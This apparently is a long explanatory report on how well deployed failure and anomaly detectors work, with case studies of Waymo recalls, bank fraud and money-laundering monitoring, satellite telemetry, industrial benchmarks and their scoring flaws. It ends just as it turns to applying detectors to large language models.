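American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) says that some of its cars stopped or began to stop for such a bus, then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out. The cars detected the bus but responded wrongly, so a test that scored only whether the software recognised a school bus would have counted each case as a success.

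Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the affected cars on 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, the agency opened a query into whether the update had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the update.

Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the update, which suggests the fix may not have worked, but isn't conclusive. If there were 10 incidents in the six months before an update and 12 in the year after it, most would have come after the update even though the monthly rate fell from 1.7 to 1. Waymo's fleet was also growing and schools had begun to watch for violations, both of which could have raised the count. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After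 the* (2026) notes that NHTSA has withheld the total, which makes the real numbers harder to assess. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

Waymo says it has received no citations involving school buses since March, but some violations may have gone uncited, because a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or police officer records it and somebody follows it up. The query is also meant to establish what caused the later incidents. Until it does, nobody outside the company can say whether the cars still leave too early or now fail to recognise buses at all.

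### Too many requests for help

In December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic. According to a Waymo blog post published a few days later, its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion.

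According to the company, the cars noticed the unusual condition and responded as designed, but there was not enough capacity to answer their requests. The company is the only source for this account, which does not include the number of requests or the length of the waits.

A surge in requests for help can quickly overwhelm a company's assistants. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. The 500 requests an hour keep about eight assistants busy, so a company with 20 seems well prepared. In a power cut, each car might need help after every 10 minutes of driving. The 20 assistants can answer 1,200 requests an hour, which is enough to keep only 200 cars moving. Once the queue settled, about 800 cars would be standing still at any time.

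A shift affects many cars at the same time, so their requests for human confirmation aren't independent. A test of one car at one dark traffic light would not reveal this problem. Waymo said it would give its cars specific information about power cuts so that they could proceed with fewer checks. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes human confirmation in a situation where the company had thought it worthwhile.

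### What crash rates add

Waymo has a strong argument that its cars are safe despite these failures. According to company figures reported in TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, its cars have driven more than 170 million miles autonomously and had 13 times fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers. Rivers cites a more recent claim of 95% fewer serious crashes. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but the difference is large, and the company reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents that led to the November recall.

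An average over all miles can hide poor performance in rare conditions. Suppose human drivers had one serious crash every 5 million miles, or 34 in 170 million miles. An automated fleet with 13 times fewer would have two or three over the same distance. If the fleet drove one mile in 10,000 in lanes closed for construction, and each of those 17,000 miles were 100 times as dangerous as an average mile of human driving, they would add only about a third of a crash to the expected total. The company could still correctly report that its cars were much safer than human drivers, even though construction workers faced a serious risk.

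The crash rate suggests that riding in a Waymo is safer than riding with an average driver, but the incidents show that Waymo's cars can't always recognise when they should not proceed. People also drive into floods and past closure signs. None of these reports compares how often people and Waymo's cars do so, so the incidents can't show that the cars handle such conditions worse than people would.

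Tesla's figures are harder to interpret because a human supervises FSD, so any crash rate measures the software and the driver together. If drivers correct most of the software's mistakes, the rate can look good even when the detector is poor. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and said the analysis behind Tesla's safety claims was weak and misleading. NHTSA has asked the company for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, which would help investigators calculate a more reliable rate, but they would also need complete and timely crash reports. In October 2025 the agency opened an audit of Tesla because many reports had arrived several months or more after the crashes, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

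### What the companies don't disclose

Neither company has published a false alarm rate or a miss rate for the detectors involved in these cases. Tesla may give NHTSA such figures in response to the agency's questions, but it can ask the agency to keep them confidential.

In its recall reports on floods and freeways, Waymo left blank the fields for the cause of the defect and for any warning that can occur, although it gave a partial explanation elsewhere in the freeway report. The reports describe failures, but not how often cars detected deep water and stopped, stopped for a harmless puddle, or asked for remote assistance and got a wrong answer. Researchers routinely report such numbers for the experimental monitors that look for runways and missed pedestrians.

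Some of these figures would be fairly easy to produce. Road agencies keep schedules of planned lane closures, so Waymo could count how many closures its cars reached, how many they recognised from their own sensors, and how many they entered. Waymo could then calculate a miss rate from a list it did not draw up, which would include the closures its cars handled correctly.

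## Do fraud monitors notice new kinds of behaviour?

Banks have an outside check on their fraud detectors, because customers complain about payments they did not make. These complaints reveal frauds the bank missed, but they can take weeks to arrive. Until then, the bank has to judge its detector mainly by the payments the detector flagged.

### From payment to complaint

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system modelled on the one their industrial partner uses every day. It has five layers:

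1. The payment terminal checks things like the PIN and the available balance.
2. Blocking rules refuse payments that look clearly fraudulent. The real rules are secret, but one might refuse any internet payment to an unsecured website.
3. Scoring rules rate the payments that got through. For example, a payment might score 0.95 if the same card was used on another continent less than an hour earlier.
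4. A trained classifier estimates the probability of fraud from many features at once, including how the payment compares with the cardholder's usual spending.
5. Investigators phone the cardholders behind the most suspicious payments and label each payment genuine or fraudulent.

Only about 0.2% of the payments in the study were fraudulent, and the researchers assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. Payments on the other cards have no label until a customer disputes them. If nobody disputes them within a set time, such as a month, the bank counts them as genuine.

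### How a new fraud stays hidden

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give the example of a day when criminals use 50 cards fraudulently and investigators find 40 of them among the 100 cards they check. Suppose a new scheme then affects another 50 cards a day, and the classifier gives all of them low scores.

| | Before the new scheme | After it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Defrauded cards | 50 | 100 |
| Defrauded cards among the 100 checked | 40 | 40 |
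| Share of checks that find fraud | 40% | 40% |
| Share of defrauded cards found | 80% | 40% |

The bank knows the third row the same evening, and that row hasn't changed. The bank can't work out the last row until the complaints come in. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls this wait the "blind period".

The measure in the third row can improve just because there is more fraud. In the real data, every classifier's alerts were most accurate in February 2015, the month with the most defrauded cards. A wave of familiar fraud can therefore make a detector look better even while the detector misses a new scheme.

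Besides arriving late, labels depend partly on which payments investigators check. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) explains that the investigators' findings determine both the system's measured success and the new examples it learns from. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. If the classifier gives a new kind of fraud low scores, investigators don't check it and the classifier gets no recent examples of it. If the customer also overlooks the fraud, it enters the training data as a genuine payment, which teaches the classifier to accept similar payments.

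A standard remedy gives each labelled payment a weight:

weight = P(checked) / P(checked, given this payment)

Suppose investigators check 1% of payments overall. A payment with a 50% chance of being checked gets a weight of 0.02, while one with a 2% chance gets 0.5, which is 25 times as much. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found that this weighting made the alerts less accurate, because the payments most likely to be fraud got the smallest weights. The weighting did work when they drew the labelled payments at random from those above €500, so the difficulty comes from choosing payments because they look suspicious.

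Checking some payments at random would produce labels that don't depend on the classifier, but it would take investigators a lot of time. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, 100 random checks a day would find about one fraud every five days. The researchers expect investigators to ignore requests for random checks, since each one takes time away from a more suspicious payment. Investigators do label some payments that the classifier didn't select, because they usually go through all the recent payments on a defrauded card. These extra labels reveal a new scheme only if the same card also triggered an alert.

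### Retraining without an alarm

The classifier in this system adapts without a drift test. The bank simply retrains it every day on the latest labels.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues replayed more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders to measure how much late labels harm fraud detection. A classifier with complete labels for the past week, which no bank could have, did better than one whose labels were at least a week old. Payments had evidently changed enough within days to affect detection.

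The researchers trained one classifier on the investigators' recent findings and another on the older, more complete labels, then averaged their probabilities. This gave more accurate alerts than training a single classifier on all the data, where the few recent findings have little influence. The researchers also created abrupt changes by joining non-consecutive months. The share of checked cards that proved fraudulent then fell by 7.7% with the combined method and by 12.5% with a classifier that used only the older labels.

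Daily retraining seems sensible when change is constant, but it doesn't show what has changed, and it can't help until somebody has labelled examples of the new fraud. Investigators can respond sooner by writing a new rule once they recognise the scheme. So the people who notice new behaviour in this system are mostly customers and investigators, and the software is then updated with what they find.

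### An opponent who adapts

A new scanner may confuse a hospital's software by accident, but criminals change their methods deliberately to avoid detection. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* points out that they do so while keeping the statistical profile of legitimate payments. If they succeed, the inputs look normal and a drift test has little to detect.

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split their deposits to stay below the limit. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) studied 11 banks in 2020, and one said that most of its suspicious activity reports were about this. The splitting created a pattern that staff could recognise, but the limit is public, so the bank knew what kind of evasion to look for. It is harder to anticipate how criminals will get around a secret fraud score, which they can test by making small payments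 and seeing which go through.

One response is to look for something that would be expensive for criminals to change. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) starts from signals that are weak evidence about any single account, such as the use of a promotion or a disguised device. It combines them with information about how an organised group's accounts are connected. To avoid detection, the group would have to operate on a smaller scale or pay to spread out the places where it collects its money. The method worked in two real incidents, one of which had only about 10% of its labels. However, the claim that attackers have no cheap countermeasure rests on economic reasoning, and two incidents can't show what attackers would do after studying the method for a year.

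Another response is to combine several kinds of detector. *ChequeMark* (2026), a system for detecting fraudulent cheque deposits, adds an anomaly detector and an analysis of links between accounts to an ordinary trained classifier. In an offline test with new fraud patterns, the two additions partly made up for the classifier's failures. But the designers chose those patterns, and nobody was trying to get past all three parts at once.

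A drift test can also miss a large change unrelated to evasion. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026) examined stored Bitcoin transactions in which the illicit share fell from about 14% to under 2%. The detectors' F1 score fell sharply; F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of illicit transactions found. The drift test, maximum mean discrepancy computed on the inputs, did not jump at that point, and its correlation with F1 was −0.23.

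Part of such a collapse occurs because illicit transactions become rarer, as with rare OOD scans. If a detector always finds 80% of illicit transactions and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate ones, its F1 falls from 0.83 to 0.58 when the illicit share drops from 14% to 2%, even though the detector distinguishes the two kinds as well as before.

### Watching the scores

Labels arrive late and inputs can mislead, so a company can monitor the classifier's scores instead. *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro, 2019) describes such a system. All three authors worked for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software and planned to include the system in its product.

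The system compares the scores from roughly the last half day, *t*, with those from the three days before, *r*. It sorts each set into a histogram and computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ KL(*t* ‖ *m*) + ½ KL(*r* ‖ *m*)

Here *m* is the average of the two histograms, and KL is the measure of difference used for ensembles, but with base-2 logarithms. The divergence is 0 for identical histograms and 1 for histograms that don't overlap. If the histograms have only a "low" and a "high" bar, and the share of payments with high scores triples from 2% to 6%, the divergence is about 0.008.

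The system raises an alarm when the divergence exceeds the 95th percentile of its past values. It would therefore raise alarms even if nothing ever changed, because about 5% of payments would arrive while the divergence was above the threshold.

The company can't tell from an alarm alone how to respond. Pinto and colleagues give the example of a popular sale and a fraud attack, which can both shift the scores. The company might want to loosen the classifier during the sale but should tighten it during the attack. The system therefore trains a second model to separate the recent payments from the earlier ones, and shows staff the 100 payments that best explain the difference.

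The researchers replayed 22 million payments from two Feedzai customers, a transport company and an online shop. They gave data scientists who worked with these payments 52 reports from alarms and 48 from quiet periods, without saying which were which. The data scientists were more confident that the alarm reports were real (p = 0.037), but there was no clear difference for the online shop alone (p = 0.37). They also did not see significantly clearer patterns in the alarm reports across the two customers. Some said they had been too busy to examine the reports closely, which would probably also happen in normal use.

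People became more confident in the alarms after seeing a chart of how much the divergence fell when the top payments were removed. This is weak support, because the divergence can fall only if it was high to begin with, so the chart also revealed that the divergence had been high.

In one of the shop's datasets, the highest peak came when Feedzai deployed a new version of the classifier, so the monitor had correctly detected a change that the staff had made themselves. Pinto and colleagues don't report how many frauds the alarms would have caught, or how much sooner they would have come than the customers' complaints. A small attack would be especially hard to detect this way. One of the datasets had about 40,000 payments a day, and 50 fraudulent ones with ordinary scores would hardly change the histogram.

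### The spending shock of 2020

Within weeks, COVID-19 changed how people spent and borrowed. Someone who had always shopped in person might suddenly buy everything online, and a system that compares payments with past habits could wrongly flag those purchases as fraud.

In August 2020, the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks that together held around 88% of UK bank assets. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports that around 35% of them, or about nine banks, said the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse. The survey recorded only whether an effect was small or large.

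The published results don't separate fraud models from others. Bholat and colleagues think that rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, where lenders let borrowers postpone payments, probably harmed the models, and they say that models had to be recalibrated. This suggests that many of the affected models dealt with lending. Forbearance also delays the labels, since a lender can't yet tell which of these borrowers would have defaulted. Some of the banks that reported no harm may have been unable to measure it.

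The survey results also don't show which signal came first. A bank might have noticed a drift alarm, a jump in refused payments or a rise in complaints, but its staff also knew about the lockdown from the news. The survey is good evidence that a real shift damaged models in service and that banks responded by recalibrating them, but not that a detector gave the warning. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) concluded that banks needed more continuous monitoring.

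### Seven thousand money-laundering alerts

Money laundering is harder to monitor than card fraud because there is usually no cardholder to complain. A bank's software flags transactions, staff investigate some of them, and the bank reports the suspicious ones to the authorities, but it may never learn whether those reports were correct.

One community bank in the GAO study reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018. It investigated 60 and reported nine, or about 0.1%. The GAO estimated the cost at $4,088 per report, which comes to about $5 per alert, so staff must have dismissed most alerts quickly. The study covered 11 banks, which don't represent the whole industry. An undated industry paper on the website of Swift, the bank-messaging network, estimates that 2% to 10% of alerts become reports, and that less than 10% of reports are immediately useful to police. By those estimates, fewer than 1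 alert in 100 leads to a report police can use immediately.

Reports can still be useful despite these yields. The GAO estimated that 72% of investigators at six federal agencies had used reports from banks, including routine ones about cash, in their work between 2015 and 2018. But *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) compared European countries and found diminishing returns from more reports at best, and at worst little or no relationship between reports and convictions. Convictions are a narrow measure, since a report can also help police to trace money or find a suspect in another crime.

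Banks have asked for more feedback on whether their reports are useful, according to the GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019). But law enforcement agencies usually don't record whether a report was useful, according to MeriTalk's coverage of a later GAO audit, so the Treasury office that collects the reports can't tell the banks.

Missing feedback also makes improvements hard to judge. Bholat and colleagues mention a large UK bank that cut its false positives by 70% with machine learning. That saves a lot of work, and a bank can measure the reduction because staff know which alerts they dismiss, but they don't know about laundering that both the old and new systems missed. A bank could also cut false positives by raising its alert threshold, and might not find out for years what it had stopped catching.

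### Why banks publish so little

No bank or payment company appears to have published a case in which a deployed anomaly detector caught a new kind of fraud before customers or investigators did. Public results on how well such detectors work against criminals who use AI are just as scarce.

There are good reasons for the secrecy. A criminal who knew which change in behaviour had set off an alarm could avoid that change next time. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues were not allowed to publish even one real blocking rule. American law also generally forbids banks from disclosing their reports of suspicious activity. Researchers often have to work without any of the relevant data. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), a study of when a fraud team has enough recent evidence to let software decide, used no proprietary data from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance or its customers.

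Secrecy hides both successes and failures, so the lack of published catches doesn't show that the detectors don't work. Because of this secrecy, outsiders have to rely on replay studies, which run detectors on past payments and so can't show how criminals would respond to them.

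## Do anomaly detectors work in factories, plants and spacecraft?

Engineers use anomaly detectors to look for faults. These detectors rate each reading in a stream of measurements, such as the water level in a tank, by how far it departs from the normal pattern. Faults should be easier to detect than new kinds of fraud because a satellite, unlike a fraudster, doesn't change its behaviour to avoid detection, and its sensors measure the same parts for years. Researchers have often published scores above 0.9 out of 1 for these detectors, but many of the tests were badly flawed.

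### Benchmarks that one line of code can solve

In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined four popular collections of test data, including one from Yahoo and one from NASA. They tried to separate the labelled anomalies from the normal readings with a single line of code, using only basic operations such as averages and differences. This worked for 316 of Yahoo's 367 series, or 86%. For 193 of them, it was enough to compare each jump between consecutive readings with a fixed limit.

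Wu and Keogh used the labels to find the best settings for each series separately, so nobody could have installed these one-line detectors in advance. Still, the result shows that most of the anomalies were obvious, so finding them is weak evidence that a complicated neural network works well. In about half of the NASA series, the anomaly changed the readings by several orders of magnitude. Wu and Keogh thought that perhaps only 10% of the NASA series were even mildly challenging.

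Many labels were also wrong or arbitrary. In one series from NASA's Curiosity rover, a reading froze three times, but only one was labelled as an anomaly. A detector that found all three would be scored as raising two false alarms. A series on New York taxi demand had five labelled events, and Wu and Keogh found at least seven more that were just as unusual, including Independence Day.

The data were unrealistic in other ways. In three NASA series, a single anomaly took up more than half the test period. Many of Yahoo's anomalies came near the end of a series, so a detector that always flagged the last reading would have done quite well.

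Wu and Keogh built a replacement collection in which every test series contains exactly one anomaly, and the detector only has to locate it. This makes scoring simple, but it doesn't test whether a detector raises false alarms when nothing is wrong, which they suggest measuring separately. Liu and Paparrizos (2024), in *The Elephant in the Room*, assembled a larger benchmark of 1,070 series from 40 datasets, and newer work such as *PaAno* (2026) uses it.

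### How random guesses beat published methods

The usual scoring rule, called point adjustment, made the results even less reliable. An anomaly can last for hundreds of readings, and a detector that flags any one of them gets credit for all of them. This is sensible in that one alert is enough for an engineer to act, but it means one lucky alarm can count as hundreds of correct ones, while each false alarm still counts only once.

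Suppose a detector flags 1% of readings at random. It misses an anomaly of 100 readings only if it misses every one of them, so the probability that it gets full credit is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

In a stream of 10,000 readings, the detector flags about one anomalous reading and 99 normal ones. Its F1 score, the measure used for the Bitcoin detectors, is about 0.01. If it flags any part of the anomaly, point adjustment counts 100 readings as correctly flagged and 99 as false alarms, which raises its F1 to 0.67. If the anomaly is 500 readings long, the detector is almost certain to flag at least one of them, and its adjusted F1 is about 0.91.

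*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) compared random scores with seven published methods on five standard datasets. The table gives the F1 scores with and without point adjustment.

| Dataset | Random, adjusted | Best method, adjusted | Random, unadjusted | Best method, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water treatment (SWaT) | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 | 0.810 |
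| Water distribution (WADI) | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 | 0.570 |
| Curiosity rover (MSL) | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 | 0.217 |
| NASA satellite (SMAP) | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 | 0.333 |
| Computer servers (SMD) | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 | 0.529 |

With point adjustment, random scores beat every method on four of the five datasets. The exception was the server data, where anomalies are short (90 readings on average), so a random detector is less likely to flag one by chance.

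The unadjusted scores separate real detectors from random ones on the water and server data, but barely on the Curiosity data. About 10.5% of the Curiosity readings are anomalous, so a detector that flagged every reading would have an F1 of 0.190. The best published method reached 0.217. Kim and colleagues also tried using the size of the readings as the anomaly score, with no trained model. This reached 0.239 on the Curiosity data, better than all seven methods, and 0.781 on the water-treatment data, better than four of them.

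Researchers have since proposed many replacements for point adjustment. In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested several of them with random detectors on six benchmarks. None of the new measures was easy to fool with a single random run, but some became unreliable when Lyu took the best of several runs, one of them after only three. Measures based on precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of anomalies found) were much more reliable. A researcher who tries many versions of a detector and publishes only the best can therefore still get a misleading score on some of the new measures.

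### NASA's detector in use

The NASA data come from a project to build a working detector. Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding*, trained a separate neural network for each channel of telemetry, the stream of measurements that a spacecraft sends to Earth. The network predicts the next reading from the previous 250 and from a record of commands sent to the spacecraft. The detector then smooths the prediction errors and flags those above a threshold:

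threshold = μ + *z*σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of recent errors. The detector tries values of *z* between 2.5 and 10 to find a threshold that isolates a few errors much larger than the rest.

A further step, called pruning, removes alarms that don't stand out clearly. In one example, the two largest errors that raised alarms were 0.0140 and 0.0107, and the largest error below the threshold was 0.0099. The drop from the first error to the second is 23%, more than the required 10%, so the first alarm stays. The drop from the second to the third is only 7%, so the detector cancels the second alarm.

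Hundman and colleagues tested the detector on 105 anomalies they had identified from incident reports on Curiosity and SMAP, a satellite that measures soil moisture. The detector found 80% of them, and 87.5% of its alarms were correct. Without pruning, it found 85%, but fewer than half of its alarms were correct. The researchers counted each anomaly once, however long it lasted, which avoids the worst effect of point adjustment. The detector found 90% of the 62 anomalies that well-chosen fixed limits would probably have caught, and 69% of the other 43.

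These results overstate how well the detector would perform in normal service, as Hundman and colleagues acknowledge. They tested it on only about five days of data around each anomaly, and only in channels known to contain one. The detector raised about 12 false alarms across 82 channels. At the same rate, 700 channels would produce roughly 20 false alarms a day.

In October 2017, Hundman and colleagues began a live trial with SMAP's engineers, covering more than 700 channels. The detector found "several confirmed anomalies". This is one of the few published cases of a learned detector catching real faults in service, but the paper doesn't report how many it caught or whether the existing alarms would have caught them too. The team reduced false alarms by raising the score needed to trigger an alarm in channels that had too many. False alarms were still a major obstacle to making the detector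 central to the engineers' work, and the team warns that having to investigate even a couple of them can put people off.

### Planned events that look like faults

The European Space Agency (ESA) worked with its own spacecraft engineers on a more realistic benchmark, described in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2024). It contains data from two missions, with more than 700 million readings each. The engineers labelled both real anomalies and "rare nominal events", which are unusual but expected changes, such as a planned manoeuvre or reset. The second mission had 31 anomalies and 613 rare nominal events.

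The table shows the detector that Kotowski and colleagues ranked best in each test. Both anomalies and rare nominal events count as targets, and the precision figure includes a penalty for flagging a lot of normal time.

| Test | Best detector | Precision | Events found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission 1, 6 channels | Adapted version of NASA's | 99.9% | 42% |
| Mission 1, all 58 monitored channels | Adapted version of NASA's | 5% | 87% |
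| Mission 2, 11 channels | Isolation forest | 95% | 94% |
| Mission 2, all 47 monitored channels | Five-standard-deviation rule | 20% | 97% |

An isolation forest flags readings that a few random cuts can separate from the rest. The best detector on the full second mission was an even simpler rule that flags any reading more than five standard deviations from the average.

Precision fell sharply when the detectors monitored every channel. The small tests also contained fewer events, but this doesn't fully explain the drop, because NASA's detector still had much lower precision on the small set of channels when it was trained on all channels. Each extra channel adds false alarms, as each extra measurement does in a hospital. The channels are also connected, so a false alarm in one can spread to others.

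Counting planned events as successes also hides how poorly the detectors identify real anomalies. When Kotowski and colleagues looked only at the nine in the second mission's test data, no detector could accurately pick them out. An engineer would have had to look for the real faults among many correct reports of manoeuvres and resets.

Two later studies report better results on the same data. Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, retrained their detectors every month on the previous month's data, without labels. They found 41% of events on the first mission, with a precision of 85%, and 62% on the second, with a precision of 72%. But on the second mission their detector flagged about 20% of normal readings. The precision could still be high because they merged alarms less than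 six hours apart into one event, so a long false alarm counted only once. They also chose a different type of detector for each mission after studying its complete data, which an operator couldn't do at launch.

Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, trained networks on labelled past events instead. On the full first mission, their best network had a precision of 83% and found 63% of events, while the better of two methods without labels had a precision of 8%. This comparison may be unfair, because the network may have been scored on individual readings, whereas the other methods were scored on events. Nguyen and colleagues define accuracy as the number of events found divided by the total of found, missed and falsely reported events. The network's precision and recall would give an accuracy of 56%, but they list 98%.

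### What satellite operators report

The best evidence comes from operators that use detectors in their daily work. *AI-based Novelty Detection in Space Operations* (Helmsauer, Del Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes three years of experience at the German Space Operations Center. Since 2022, the center's detector has run once a day on more than 1,000 measurements from two radar satellites. It splits each measurement into overlapping 90-minute windows, each about one orbit long, and compares them with data from the past year and the past month. An unusual window raises a high-priority alarm only if neighbouring windows are unusual too.

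For most continuous measurements, such as voltages and temperatures, the detector found all relevant anomalies in the period analysed. It raised more false alarms on measurements that jump between fixed values, such as status flags. Some false alarms occurred because the software's smoothing step distorted regular signals, such as the satellite's position, near the edges of each period. Engineers reported such problems on an internal web page, and the developers added a way to reclassify manoeuvres and maintenance as normal.

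Helmsauer and colleagues don't give the number of anomalies or a false alarm rate. They also developed the system themselves, though at the organisation that uses it. "All relevant anomalies" can only mean the ones somebody knew about. Still, the engineers have kept the detector in service for years, and the centre has extended it to other missions. The emphasis on false alarms makes sense, because some of the centre's satellites send about 80,000 kinds of measurement each, so one false alarm per measurement per year would mean about 220 a day.

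ESA had similar results with an earlier detector. According to ESA's *Novelty Detection*, the detector flagged past anomalies on three spacecraft well before fixed limits did, and caught some that the limits missed. Those results came from replaying past data, but flight engineers also check the detector's results every day. ESA says false alarms are very rare but gives no figure.

EUMETSAT, which operates Europe's weather satellites, is more cautious. In *Enhancing Machine Learning Analysis of Satellite HKTM*, Trollope, Van Der Steichel and colleagues (2025) ran two detectors side by side on data from the Sentinel-3 satellites. The detectors found real faults and impacts from debris or tiny meteorites. Trollope and colleagues consider it well established that such tools detect unusual behaviour much faster than people do. But as satellites age, their readings drift away from the training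 data, and the detectors flag many readings that are new but harmless.

A detector can also raise so many alarms for one fault that the original cause is hard to find. One Sentinel-3 instrument has sensors cooled to below −193 °C. When the cooling stops, temperatures change across the spacecraft and some heaters respond. The warming parts also release gas, which pushes on the satellite and changes the speed of the wheels that control its orientation. An anomaly detector can flag all of these effects. EUMETSAT therefore records which measurements influence others. If the cooling system is already flagged, the software doesn't check the measurements that depend on it. This makes the report much easier to read, but a second, unrelated fault in one of those measurements could go unnoticed.

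These accounts are also the closest thing to a public record of predictive maintenance, which means finding a worn part before it fails. For example, EUMETSAT tracks friction in the wheels that turn its satellites. Operators of factories and power plants may well have useful detectors, but outsiders can't check because the operators don't appear to have published comparable accounts with counts of catches and false alarms.

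### Staged attacks on a small water plant

Much of the research on water plants uses SWaT, a small but working treatment plant in Singapore that produces five gallons of drinking water a minute. *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017) describes a recording of seven days of normal operation, followed by four days with 36 staged attacks on the control system. Because the attacks were staged, the data has reliable labels, which data from ordinary plants seldom has.

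A single week of training data doesn't include summer demand or an ageing pump, so a detector trained on it might raise many false alarms in a real plant. Anomalies also make up about 12% of the SWaT test data but would probably be much rarer in a working plant, so a smaller share of the detector's alarms would be correct there, as with rare OOD scans.

Detectors can also fail on new attacks. In *A False Sense of Security?*, Kus, Wolsing and Wagner (2022) examined detectors for attacks on industrial control systems, some with published detection rates above 99%. They removed certain attacks from the training data and tested the detectors on them. For some types of attack, the detection rate fell to between 3.2% and 14.7%. The detectors were designed to recognise any departure from normal operation, but they had apparently learned to recognise particular attacks instead. The published rates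 could therefore badly mislead a plant that bought a detector to protect it against unknown attacks.

### When the lights change

Factories also use anomaly detectors to find defective products in photographs. The standard test has been MVTec AD, which *Unveiling the Unseen* (2023) describes as 5,354 photographs of ten kinds of object and five textures, with 73 types of defect. Researchers can train a detector on photographs of good products alone, so they don't need examples of every possible scratch or dent.

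MVTec AD 2 is much harder than its predecessor, MVTec AD. It has eight kinds of product, some transparent or reflective, photographed under at least four lighting conditions. Detectors are scored by AU-PRO, which measures how much of each defect they outline while wrongly marking no more than 5% of the normal area. *SuperAD* (2025) reports that mainstream methods scored below 30% on difficult products such as cans and rice. One method, MSFlow, lost 51.1% of its score when the lighting varied.

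Some newer detectors seem to cope better with changes in lighting. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) split the results of one such detector by lighting condition. In dim light, the AUROC for telling defective products from good ones fell by 2.6 points for one version of the detector and 4.0 for another, while bright light made little difference. The largest fall in any condition that included at least seven products was 6.7 points. Each version was trained only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

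They could also understate the problem in a factory, because each AUROC compares defective and good products photographed in the same light. If dim light raised every score equally, the AUROC would stay the same, but a fixed threshold would reject more good products. Google's breast-screening software had a similar problem in London, where it recalled too many women. The tests with mixed lighting can reveal this kind of error, which may partly explain why MSFlow's performance fell so much more.

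### Where detection is easier

A factory can avoid much of this trouble by putting the camera in a closed box with its own lamp. It can also measure the brightness and plot it on a control chart, which should reveal a failing lamp before the defect detector starts making errors. A hospital that receives scans from many machines, or a car that drives at night, has much less control over its inputs.

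Detectors also catch more anomalies when a machine follows a routine. The SMAP satellite does much the same thing on every orbit, while the Curiosity rover drives, drills and takes photographs on an irregular schedule. In Hundman and colleagues' test, the detector found 86% of the anomalies on SMAP but only 69% of those on Curiosity. But a slightly larger share of its alarms were correct on Curiosity, so an irregular schedule doesn't necessarily mean more false alarms.

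Operators usually have a record of the commands they sent to a machine, and this can explain many unusual readings. A detector that receives this record doesn't have to flag a planned manoeuvre as an anomaly. ESA's benchmark hides the names of commands and channels to protect the missions, so its results may underestimate what an operator could achieve with full information. EUMETSAT is also adding engineers' expectations about ageing and the seasons to its software, so that a slow, predicted change doesn't raise an alarm.

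Many satellite faults develop slowly enough that a daily or weekly report is useful. Engineers have time to compare an alarm with years of records from the same satellite and to consult its designers. The detectors are useful partly because of this time, which a plant operator would not have if a pump failed within seconds.

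## Can such detectors be applied to large language models?

A satellite repeats much the same orbit, so its operators know what normal readings look like. A large language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, has no such routine. Its developers train it on a vast body of text that they mostly don't disclose, and almost anything a user types is a legitimate input. A question about an obscure Sumerian tablet may be harmless yet unlike nearly everything in the training data, while a request for help breaking into a company's network may closely resemble thousands of web pages the model was trained on. A detector that flagged unfamiliar text would then flag the harmless question and miss the harmful request.

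A language model's outputs are also harder to monitor. A chest X-ray classifier returns 14 scores, which a hospital can count and chart, while a language model can write a poem or a computer program. If the model works as an agent, its actions also change its later inputs, but most standard drift tests assume that one case doesn't affect the next. For example, an agent may edit a file and later reopen it, so one early mistake can make all its later inputs unusual.

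### Why perplexity misleads

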